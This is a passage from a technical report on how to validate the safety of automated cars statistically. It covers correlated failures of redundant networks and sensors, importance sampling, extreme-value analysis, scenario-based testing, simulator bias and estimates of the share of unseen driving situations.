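|---|---|---|
| Correlation, same training images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Correlation, separate training images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Average accuracy, same training images | 91% | 72% |
| Average accuracy, separate training images | 90% | 66% |

Varying the architecture and starting values made almost no difference to the correlation. Training the networks on separate data lowered it, but not enough for a second network to help much with testing, and the networks also became less accurate.

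They also sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation dropped to about 0.25 on the images where the networks were most uncertain. It was close to 1 where both were most confident, so when one network was wrong on those images, the other almost always was too. Wrong labels may explain part of this, because a mislabelled image counts as an error for both networks. Whatever the cause, a car cannot catch such errors by checking whether its networks disagree or seem unsure.

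Next, they tried to remove the correlation through training, by penalising each network for favouring a wrong answer that the other had given. With a very heavy penalty, the correlation on EMNIST fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91 to about 72 per cent. A light penalty worked best, lowering the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent.

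With five networks, at least one gave the right answer for 96 per cent of the letters, and training for independence raised this to 97 per cent at best. Five independent networks of the same accuracy would all be wrong on only two or three letters in a million. Another penalty produced negative correlations but improved performance even less.

Giving the networks different inputs lowered the correlation more than training them differently. In a last experiment, five networks received views of three-dimensional models of handwritten digits, each from a different angle, as a crude substitute for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25 without any special training, and adding the penalty brought no useful improvement. Gottschalk and colleagues stress that these results are preliminary, come from small academic tasks and do not carry over directly to cameras, laser scanners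 and radar. At the lowest correlations they found, redundancy would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

### Camera and laser scanner

More recent data come from real sensors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one detector that uses only cameras and another that uses only a laser scanner on the same street scenes. For each of 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes, a public driving collection, they recorded whether both detectors found it, only one did, or neither. They don't report the correlation between the misses, but it follows from their counts:

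| Distance | Camera misses | Scanner misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

At close range, where a miss is most urgent, the correlation is well below the 0.57 to 0.74 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for pairs of networks without special training. The sensors partly compensate for each other. The camera alone found 16.8 per cent of traffic cones but only 2.9 per cent of trucks, and Cao and colleagues attribute such differences to object size. Even a correlation of 0.16, however, limits the benefit of a second channel to roughly a factor of six.

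These figures are a rough guide at best. The miss rates are far too high for a safety target, because the count includes distant and half-hidden objects, is taken at single moments, and treats a badly placed detection as a miss. Nobody can tell from them how strongly the failures of two good channels would be correlated if each missed one object in 10,000. The results also depend on the two detectors chosen, and the comparison does not include radar.

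Sensor faults can also be correlated. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence a reasonable assumption for isolated disturbances, such as low sun that blinds a camera while the radar still measures distance. The assumption fails for calibration faults, where the software uses incorrect relative positions for the sensors. Each sensor then appears to work normally, but their measurements no longer match. Independence can also fail when an outside disturbance coincides with wear inside a sensor, and monitoring software designed for single faults may miss the combination.

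### The price of proving independence

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that measuring the correlation ρ between channels precisely enough to show that it is low would take almost as much driving as testing the whole system directly. To get most of the benefit of independence, ρ must be no larger than *p*, which was 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ in their best case. An estimate of ρ from *N* trials has a typical error of about 1/√*N*, even if the channels are independent. The testing needed to make that error small enough is about 2.7 divided by the tolerable failure rate of the whole system. In the best case, this comes to 13.5 billion kilometres, compared with 15 billion for testing the system directly.

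The system fails exactly when both channels fail, so joint failures are as rare as the system failures that the developer wanted to avoid counting. In 15 billion kilometres, independent channels, each at its maximum permitted failure rate, would fail together about three times. With ρ at 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, they would fail together about six times. Chance variation makes these counts hard to tell apart, so the estimate of 13.5 billion kilometres is, if anything, too low.

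Settling for a weaker claim doesn't help either. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 kilometres, and the developer wants to show only that the second fails in at most one in 100 of the cases where the first has failed. At 95 per cent confidence, this takes about 300 failures of the first channel, with the second working every time, and the car would have to drive about three million kilometres to produce them. The developer could then claim that the system fails at most once per million kilometres, but a direct test of the system would have supported the same claim over the same distance.

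Redundancy therefore shortens a test only if the developer has some reason to expect independence other than joint failures counted on the road.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers debated this long before cars used neural networks. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, in the hope that they make different mistakes, and a voting mechanism compares the outputs. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), an earlier version of Butler and Finelli's paper on very low failure rates, examines a system with three such programs that fails when at least two of them are wrong.

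Suppose each program gives a wrong output with probability 10⁻⁶ and runs once per second. If the errors are independent, the probability that two or more programs are wrong at the same time is about 3*p*², or 3 × 10⁻¹². Over 3,600 runs, the probability of a system failure is then about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli can say only that it lies somewhere between 0 and about 10⁻². The programs are equally reliable in both cases, so the assumption of independence alone accounts for a factor of a million.

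They also adapt an argument from Miller to show why testing cannot justify the assumption. If the whole system is to fail with probability below 10⁻⁹, any two of its programs must fail together with probability below 10⁻⁹. Confirming this for even one pair takes as much testing as confirming the target for the whole system.

Butler and Finelli do accept independence for physical faults in hardware. Components in separate housings, with separate power supplies and good shielding, are unlikely to break at the same moment. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and people who read the same specification can misunderstand it in the same way. Two neural networks trained on entirely separate images can likewise share a mistake if the people who labelled both sets followed the same wrong instruction.

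### Partial credit

Different sensors are more plausibly independent than different programs, for physical reasons. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that the light in a scene determines what a camera records but should not change a laser scanner's signal. Once the weather and layout are fixed, they expect the remaining disturbances in the two sensors to be at most very weakly related.

An invented example shows why the condition about weather matters. Suppose each channel fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per kilometre in clear weather and 10⁻³ in fog, and fog accounts for 5 per cent of the driving. Within each kind of weather, the failures are independent. The average failure probability of one channel is then about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Squaring this average gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ for a joint failure, but the correct value is 5 × 10⁻⁸, about 14 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from fog.

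The second channel still makes the system almost 1,200 times more reliable than a single channel. To claim this improvement, the developer has to measure the failure rates separately for each condition that impairs both sensors, and argue from physics that nothing else links their failures. Omitting a shared condition makes the result too optimistic. Betschinske and colleagues likewise accept redundancy as a way to reduce testing only if the developer rules out shared causes of failure or includes them in the statistical model. Either requires detailed knowledge of the system's internal structure, which a carmaker that buys a finished component may not have.

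The simple safe-stop subsystem described earlier can also earn credit from checking its program instead of counting joint failures. Suppose the program stops the car whenever a distance sensor reports an obstacle ahead, and an assessor who has seen the verification is 99 per cent sure that the program has no faults. For the remaining 1 per cent, the assessor assumes the worst, that the program fails every time the main system does. If the sensor were perfect, the probability that both fail would be at most 0.01*p*. This is about the same hundredfold credit as a correlation of 0.01 would give.

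In practice, the sensor will miss some of the same people as the main detector. If it misses 5 per cent of the people whom the detector misses, the credit falls from a hundredfold to about seventeenfold. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this share is no higher than 5 per cent, the developer needs about 60 people whom the detector missed, all of whom the sensor saw. The developer may be able to recreate such cases on a test track instead of waiting for them to occur, provided that they are typical of the detector's misses on the road.

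## Testing rare situations more often than they occur

In an afternoon on a test track, engineers can stage a situation that occurs in traffic once a year, and they can run thousands of such situations overnight in a simulator. Because rare situations are more common in these tests than in traffic, the share of failed tests is not the failure rate on the road. To estimate that rate, the developer has to correct for how often each situation occurs in traffic.

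### Importance sampling

The standard correction is importance sampling. Instead of drawing situations from their real distribution *p*(*x*), the tester draws them from a distribution *q*(*x*) in which dangerous ones are common, and gives each result the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A test of a situation that is 1,000 times as common in testing as on the road gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed tests, divided by the total number of tests.

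Suppose, with invented figures, that another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and that the automated car crashes in one of 100 such cut-ins and never otherwise. Its crash rate is one per million trips. Estimating this rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or 30 million trips simulated at natural frequencies. If the tester puts a dangerous cut-in into every second trip, each of those trips has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. After 6,000 trips there will have been about 3,000 cut-ins and 30 crashes, and the estimate is

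30 × 0.0002 / 6,000 = 10⁻⁶

This is the right answer, at the same precision, for one five-thousandth of the trips.

Suppose the car also has a fault that nobody suspects. On one ordinary trip in 100,000 a lorry stands across the lane, and the car always drives into it. This raises the true crash rate to 11 per million trips. But the test contains only about 3,000 ordinary trips, so there is a 97 per cent chance that it includes no such lorry. In that case the tester reports one crash per million trips, give or take 30 per cent, when the true rate is eleven times as high.

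In the remaining 3 per cent of cases, a single lorry crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 330 per million, thirty times too high. Over many repetitions the low and high answers average out to the correct one, which is all statisticians mean when they call the method unbiased. A developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get the low answer, and nothing in the data will look wrong. If the lorry has no chance of appearing in the test, the average is wrong too.

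A careful tester would look at the ordinary trips separately. By the failure-free formula, 3,000 of them without a crash show only that they crash less than once in 1,000 trips, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that they add less than one crash per million trips would take 3 million without a crash. Importance sampling therefore reduces the testing needed for the dangers the tester chose to emphasise. For everything else, the developer still needs either the full amount of testing or a good reason to believe that nothing goes wrong.

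Early results can help a tester decide which situations to test more often. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes a simulation of one car following another. The researchers calculated which starting conditions were safe on the assumption that the car could brake at 8 m/s², then let it brake at only 3 m/s². This left a small region of failures at the edge of the supposedly safe set. When a statistical model of where failures lay guided the sampling, the estimate's error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of runs, compared with the square root of that number for plain random sampling. The example is simple, however, and a model fitted to earlier runs has little information about a region that none of those runs came near.

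Importance sampling remains hypothetical on real roads. ISO 21448 lets developers choose test routes by how critical they are, and some engineers have planned routes around places where earlier test cars recorded interesting events. But Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had used importance sampling to calculate how many kilometres such a route saves. The tester would need to know how often every relevant combination of road, traffic and weather occurs, and collecting that information also requires driving. The tester might also mistake correlation for cause, for example by favouring a tunnel where the brake once misfired for an unrelated reason. Betschinske and colleagues consider it safe only to leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be switched off.

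### Training traffic to be dangerous

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. In its simulation, every surrounding vehicle chooses ten times a second among 33 manoeuvres: two lane changes and 31 levels of acceleration or braking. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all these choices. If a tester changes the probabilities of many choices, the products vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate.

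The researchers made the surrounding vehicles drive like the people in large collections of recorded traffic, except at critical moments, when a neural network sets the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. The network learns by trial and error and gets a higher reward when the resulting estimate of the crash rate varies less. Since almost nothing can be learned from uneventful driving, the researchers removed it from the training data. In their basic experiment, they skipped 99.8 per cent of all time steps.

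They then counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent:

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
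| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

In the first setting, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent as in natural traffic. Testing was only about 2,000 times faster, because the crashes' very unequal weights meant that about 290 crashes were needed instead of 30.

To check the result, the team also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic, and the weighted crash rates matched the rates from those tests. At the rate they found, the natural-traffic tests contain only about 37 crashes, so the team could easily have missed a 20 per cent discrepancy, or a larger one for any single type of crash.

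The speed-ups on the test tracks are less impressive than they look. A real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on empty tracks among virtual vehicles. Even the accelerated test would have required about 10,000 laps, so the researchers switched to simpler models of human driving, which reduced the number to between 100 and 200. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so its software did not have to detect them. The test therefore covered planning and control, but not the learned perception that makes validation so difficult. The experiments also did not vary the weather as a cause of crashes.

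Feng and colleagues met a version of the lorry problem during training. When the network learned only from traffic it had generated itself, the finished test underestimated the crash rate. A network that never tries a manoeuvre cannot learn that it causes crashes, and the reward can steer it away from crashes that are hard to estimate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule, under which the selected vehicle did something dangerous 1 per cent of the time. They could tell that this worked by comparing the result with the crash rate from natural traffic, which a developer who uses the method to avoid the long test will not have.

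### Later work on accelerated simulation

The same Michigan group has since applied its method to a newer version of Autoware. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles in simulated city traffic, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. They also found that the car stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, a fault the developers then fixed.

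The test was clearly useful for finding faults, but it is weak evidence for the acceleration, which is hardly necessary for a car that crashes every 330 miles. By the 30-crash rule above, about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have estimated its crash rate to within 30 per cent. The acceleration would matter for a car as safe as a human driver, because the same estimate would take ten million miles of ordinary simulation.

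The latest account of the method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. It concludes that testers should not concentrate only on extreme cases. The figure also points to a risk in accelerated testing, which saves effort by simulating less ordinary driving. The surrounding vehicles in Feng's simulation behave normally most of the time, so ordinary failures can still turn up, but they have fewer chances to do so in 91,000 runs than in 190 million.

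Other researchers try to avoid running some of the tests. In *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), models trained on a limited number of simulated tests predict the risk of further scenarios on a fine grid. Such predictions work best if the risk changes smoothly from one grid point to the next. According to Betschinske and colleagues, earlier research has shown that this smoothness cannot be assumed.

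### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling still needs crashes, if only simulated ones. Extreme-value analysis estimates how often they happen from near misses. The tester picks a measure of how close a collision was, such as the braking needed to avoid it, and keeps only values above a high threshold *u*. Under fairly general conditions, the probability that such a value exceeds *u* by more than *y* is approximately

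(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ). The tester fits both numbers to the near misses and extends the curve to the value at which a collision is unavoidable.

Suppose a car can brake at no more than 8 m/s². In 10,000 kilometres it gets into 100 situations that require more than 4 m/s², and on average they exceed that threshold by 0.5. The estimated distance between collisions then depends on the shape:

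| Shape ξ | Share of near misses that become collisions | One collision per |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.3 in a million | 44 million km |
| 0 | 3.4 in 10,000 | 298,000 km |
| 0.1 | 1.7 in 1,000 | 58,000 km |

With only 100 near misses, the typical error in ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish these three rows with any confidence. After a million kilometres and 10,000 near misses, the error falls to about 0.01, and the range narrows to 240,000–380,000 kilometres. The same distance would yield only three or four collisions, and counting them would give a much rougher estimate. The method can therefore save a lot of driving, as long as the curve keeps its shape all the way to the collision.

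Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson tried this on recordings of everyday driving in 2016 and 2017, using several measures of how critical a situation was in the direction of travel. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the predicted collision rates agreed with traffic statistics and required far less driving than the failure-free test. But their accuracy depended heavily on which measure the researchers chose, and also on how they fitted the curve. Researchers can use accident statistics to find which measure works best in everyday traffic, but no such statistics exist for a new automated car, and a measure that suits human drivers may not suit the car.

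The extrapolation assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but less so for faults in learned components. A detector that fails to register a lorry may produce no near misses before the crash, so the curve fitted to late braking will not reflect the fault.

Other researchers have proposed measuring how close the system came to braking needlessly. This addresses the problem more directly, since a false alarm just below the braking threshold is a genuine near miss, but it requires signals from inside the system. Betschinske and colleagues consider extreme-value analysis very promising but found no agreed criteria for choosing the measure.

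### From passed scenarios to a rate per kilometre

Most developers of automated cars now rely heavily on scenario-based testing. Engineers describe a situation in words ("a car cuts in"), express it in parameters such as gap and speed difference, and run it with many values. Liu, Yan and colleagues, for example, extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and sorted the possible cases by how hard the automated car would have to brake. They took more cases from the difficult ranges than from the easy, ran each case three times, and failed the car on the whole scenario if it collided even once.

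The researchers tested Autoware in 14 scenarios. Their paper reports six passes in its abstract and eight in its main text. Neither number can be converted into crashes per mile, because the test deliberately includes a higher share of hard cases than traffic does, and the passes aren't weighted by how common each scenario is.

Two cars with the same pass rate in testing can have very different crash rates on the road, depending on how often the situations they fail occur. In a hypothetical test, two cars each face 1,000 dangerous cut-ins and 1,000 encounters with a stationary lorry. The first car fails ten of the cut-ins and the second fails ten of the lorry tests, so both pass 99.5 per cent. If dangerous cut-ins occur once per 1,000 kilometres and stationary lorries once per 100,000, the first car crashes once per 100,000 kilometres and the second once per 10 million.

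Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the missing link as

θ = θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + … + θₙpₙ

where θᵢ is the probability that the car fails in scenario type *i*, and *pᵢ* is the share of that type in real driving. If testers favour hard cases within a type, they also have to reweight those results by importance sampling. The formula is simple, but a tester can choose how precisely to measure each θᵢ, whereas the shares have to come from traffic data and change with new roads and roadworks. It also works only if the list of types is complete, which is a problem of its own.

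Some simulators don't use a list of predefined scenarios. *TeraSim* (2025) reconstructs the natural mix of traffic and lets dangerous encounters arise from it, on the grounds that predefined scenarios cannot give a reliable crash rate. The estimated crash rate then depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are, rather than on how common each scenario is assumed to be.

Another proposal converts the number of scenarios into an equivalent mileage, using the average length of a scenario and cautious assumptions about overlap. Betschinske and colleagues point out that developers can use this to decide how many scenarios to run, but not which ones.

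Even for finding faults, testing from a scenario list is not always better than randomly sampled driving. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing in which engineers repair a fault as soon as a test reveals it. Suppose there are 100 scenario types, and the car fails in 1 per cent of the cases of just one type. If the developer runs 10,000 tests divided equally among the types, the faulty type gets 100, and there is a 37 per cent chance that they all miss the fault. The same number of tests sampled at random from ordinary driving would miss it 90 per cent of the time if the faulty type makes up 0.1 per cent of driving, but would almost certainly find it if that type makes up 20 per cent.

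The faults that random driving finds also tend to be the ones that matter most. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A developer could repair many such faults in a car without making it noticeably safer.

### The floor set by simulator error

Accelerated tests and large scenario collections usually run in simulation, so what they measure is the failure rate in the simulator. Feng and colleagues are explicit that by an "unbiased" estimate they mean one with the same expected value as their simulated natural traffic. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between a simulated and a real estimate into three parts:

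- the sampling error of the simulation, which shrinks with more simulated runs
- the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the true failure rates in simulation and on the road
- the sampling error of the real-world test, which shrinks with more real driving

More simulated runs reduce sampling error, but not the error caused by differences between the simulator and the road. Suppose a car crashes twice per million kilometres on the road but once per million in the simulator. Then 30 million simulated kilometres give an estimate of one crash per million, plus or minus 30 per cent, and 3 billion narrow the margin to 3 per cent. Accelerated testing reaches the same precision sooner, but the estimate is still half the road rate.

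Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator only if its estimate is within a set tolerance of the estimate from real scenarios, at a stated level of confidence. In their illustration, the car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The tolerance is two percentage points, and the required confidence is 95 per cent, but the simulator reaches only 83 per cent.

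In the example, doubling the simulated runs raises confidence to 91 per cent. Most of that gain arises because the added runs, whose results are invented, happen to include more near misses, which brings the simulated rate up to 2.55 per cent. If the rate had stayed at 2.25 per cent, doubling the runs would have raised confidence only to about 84 per cent, and an unlimited number of runs would have raised it to about 85. The simulator passes after engineers improve it and the simulated rate rises to 2.9 per cent.

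In 50,000 further runs, the accepted simulator gives a near-miss rate of between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent. The rate on the road could fall outside this range, because the simulator may still be off by two percentage points. The 500 real scenarios alone put the rate between 1.8 and 5.0 per cent, a margin of 1.6 points either way, so the simulation has not improved the estimate of how often this car has a near miss on the road. It could still help to compare two versions of the software, if the simulator's error is about the same for both.

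To use simulation for a tighter claim, the developer has to measure the simulator's error more precisely, and this takes real scenarios sampled at their natural frequencies. Even with unlimited simulated runs and a perfect simulator, confirming at 95 per cent confidence that it is accurate to within a tenth of the real failure rate θ takes roughly

384 / θ

real scenarios. For near misses in 3 per cent of scenarios, that comes to about 12,000. For a crash in one scenario per million, it is 384 million, far more than the 3 million failure-free scenarios that would directly show a rate below one per million.

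A small real sample can't validate a simulator's estimate of the crash rate, because it will usually contain no crashes. If the simulator produces none either, the two estimates agree, even though the simulator may be missing the cause of real crashes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and see their check mainly as a way to expose bad simulators. They say that to trust a good one, a developer also needs evidence about its physical models and how carefully it was built, but they leave how to combine this evidence with test results to future work. They would also like to treat the two kinds of error differently, since a crash that happens only in simulation wastes an engineer's time, while a hazard missing from the simulation can kill someone.

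Replaying recorded drives avoids part of the problem, because the sensor data are real. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice in industry, and a validated replay can spare the developer a new road test after each software change during development. If a car gets a new sensor or an existing one is moved, the recordings no longer show what the car would have measured. In 2021 a supplier announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no public details of how it works. Old recordings also become less useful as traffic changes over the years.

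### The 2025 survey's verdict

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to reduce road testing by four criteria: whether the developer can calculate the saving, how much the method threatens the validity of the result, how much research or data is still missing, and whether the method works without knowledge of how the system works inside. They used three grades, given here as good, medium and poor, and call the ratings subjective.

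| Approach | Calculable saving | Validity | Readiness | Works from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting harm into exposure, control and severity | good | medium to good | good | good |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | good | medium to good | medium to good | poor to good |
| Redundant channels | good | medium | good | poor |
| Lower confidence or safety factor | good | poor | good | good |
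| Sequential tests | good | medium | good | good |
| Bayesian statistics | good | poor to good | poor to good | good |
| Critical test routes | poor to good | poor | poor | medium to good |
| Extreme-value analysis | good | poor to good | medium | poor to good |
| Replayed recordings | good | medium | poor | poor |
| Scenario-based testing | medium to good | medium | medium | poor to good |

No approach is good on all four counts. Even where the table has "good" for readiness, the researchers found little practical guidance and few worked examples. They consider extreme-value analysis and splitting the hazardous behaviour especially worth pursuing, because engineers can also learn something from both about how the system comes close to failing. A developer could combine several approaches, for instance by replaying recordings from critical routes and counting false collision predictions instead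 of needless brakings, but the result would have the open problems of each.

Continental, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, funded the research, and two of the six authors work for its automated-driving subsidiary. A supplier that pays for test fleets would presumably welcome a shorter test, so the funding is no obvious reason to distrust the finding that none of the approaches can fully replace driving on real roads. The researchers expect this to hold even if scenario-based testing overcomes its present problems, because developers would still need data from real traffic to check that their scenarios cover it.

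## Situations missing from the test: open operating domains

To check a list of scenarios against real traffic, a developer needs some idea of what the list is missing. Engineers can list every floor, door position and range of loads for a lift, but nobody can list every relevant situation on a city street. An open domain is an operational design domain whose relevant situations cannot be listed in full or change over time. A domain can be open for three reasons.

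There may be too many situations to test. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) combines road layouts, such as roundabouts and motorways, with everything that can vary in them, such as the weather and the number and speed of obstacles, and says that testers have no coverage criteria for choosing among the combinations. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations. A situation can also be difficult even when everything in it is ordinary. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on driverless taxis, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the post of a stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Any reasonable training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, whereas it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

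Other situations don't exist yet at the time of the test. A manufacturer may launch a new kind of vehicle next year, or a city may redesign its cycle lanes.

People and other systems also react to the automated car, which creates situations that would not occur without it. Pedestrians who learn that such cars always stop may start stepping out in front of them. Driverless taxis call human assistants when they are unsure, and Koopman wants operators to prepare for events such as a power cut, when much of a fleet may call at once and create a queue that a test with ten cars cannot produce. A new software version also changes what the car encounters. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, describe a car that moves into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. A version that keeps larger distances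 would not enter the gap, so the same traffic would no longer test its lane changes.

### Estimating the missing mass

The missing mass is the probability that the next situation is of a kind not yet seen in the data. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it without knowing what the missing kinds are. Pick one observation at random and imagine that it had come last. It would have been new at that point only if its kind appears nowhere else in the data. The share of such observations is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next one will be new:

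missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

Here *n* is the number of observations and *N₁* is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*, it is still missing after *n* observations with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all kinds. Multiplying this sum by *n* + 1 gives the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* + 1 observations.

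In an invented example, a test fleet drives for 10,000 hours and meets 20 kinds of situation exactly once. The estimated rate of new kinds is 20/10,000, or 0.002 per hour, so the fleet should meet one about every 500 hours. The typical error of this estimate is √(*N₁* + 2*N₂*)/*n*, where *N₁* and *N₂* are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice, and *n* is the number of hours driven. If eight kinds were seen twice, the error is 0.0006 per hour.

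A car may handle a new situation well. But to meet a criterion of one harmful event per 10 million hours, it must fail in no more than one in 20,000 new situations, even if it never fails in familiar ones. Kläs and colleagues assume that a system always fails outside the tested scope, which would put the car's failure rate as high as 0.002 per hour.

The estimate also depends on what the engineers count as a kind, and it doesn't help anyone judge the car if the kinds are too narrow or too broad. If they treat every combination of car colours and cloud shapes as a separate kind, almost every observation is new and the missing mass is close to one. The missing mass is zero if they count all driving as one kind.

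### How slowly it falls in a heavy tail

If a domain had only 50 kinds of situation, all fairly common, the missing mass would soon be close to zero. In a heavy-tailed domain, each rare kind hardly ever occurs, but there are so many that together they make up a noticeable share of driving. In a common model of such a tail, the number of kinds that occur more often than *x* times per hour is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), where *a* is between 0 and 1 and a larger *a* means more rare kinds.

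The missing mass after *n* hours then follows in three steps:

1. The fleet has probably seen every kind that occurs much more often than once in *n* hours. What is missing consists mostly of kinds with a rate of about 1/*n* or less.
2. The number of kinds with a rate of about 1/*n* is proportional to *n*^*a*.
3. Each of them contributes about 1/*n*, so together they contribute an amount proportional to *n*^*a* × 1/*n*, which is *n*^(*a* − 1).

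Even rarer kinds are more numerous, but each contributes so little that they change only the constant of proportionality. To reduce the missing mass, the developer has to multiply the test data by these factors:

| *a* | To halve the missing mass | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

If *a* is 0.5, the fleet in the example would need 40,000 hours instead of 10,000 to reduce the missing mass to 0.001. By then, about 40 kinds would have occurred exactly once, twice as many as before. In this model, the share of observed kinds that occurred only once approaches *a*, so engineers can estimate *a* from the same data. But using that estimate to plan a much longer test assumes that the tail keeps the same shape among unseen kinds.

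Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, works out the consequences for a developer who drives, waits for failures and fixes them. He imagines two cars that each have a dangerous surprise once per million miles and complete a billion miles of testing:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
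| Kinds seen during the test | all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Surprises after fixing those seen | none, with luck | one per 1.01 million miles |

Both cars have about 1,000 surprises during the test, so counting failures cannot distinguish them. The Good-Turing estimate can, because it uses the number of kinds of surprise that occurred exactly once. The car with 100 kinds will almost certainly have none. The car with 100,000 kinds will have about 990, which puts its rate of new surprises at almost one per million miles, about the same as before the test.

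Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and he puts a question mark after the claim that the real world has a heavy tail. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he likewise says only that such a tail *could* make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing impossible. Driving data contain a different sort of heavy tail. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a power law to the random variation in how people and automated cars drive, and reports nearly identical tails in data from around the world. This is evidence about how extreme familiar behaviour can get, but it does not give a value of *a* for kinds of situation.

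The figure of 1.01 million miles also assumes that every fix works. In his later essay, Koopman doubts this for cars driven by one large trained network. He cites a press report from March 2026 that a school district had tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

### Deciding that a list of scenarios is complete

Hauer and colleagues propose a rule for when a developer can stop looking for new scenario types. They base it on the coupon collector's problem, which is like working out how many football stickers a child must buy to fill an album. The developer sorts recorded drives into types, such as lane changes and cut-ins, calculates how common each one is, and adds a hypothetical undiscovered type with probability *p_new*. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to find the number of draws, *S*,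 that is enough in, say, 99 per cent of runs. If the developer has recorded more than *S* scenarios without finding another type, the list counts as complete for types with a probability of at least *p_new*.

In one of the paper's examples, the developer has 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. For a *p_new* of one in 10,000, *S* is 46,561, which is below 50,000, so the list passes. For a *p_new* of one in 100,000, the reported *S* is 512,982, so the developer has to keep recording.

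They note that the rarest type largely determines the result. The simulation adds little to the failure-free formula, which gives 46,100 and 461,000 for the same two cases. Their own city examples also come to about 460,000 in the second case, so 512,982 looks like an error. Where some known types are rarer than the imaginary one, the simulation overstates the number of scenarios needed. With 30 city types, the rarest at one in 10,000, it gives 46,007 scenarios to find a new type of one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, while the formula gives 3,000. The simulation's figure is higher because it includes the scenarios needed to encounter types that the developer already has.

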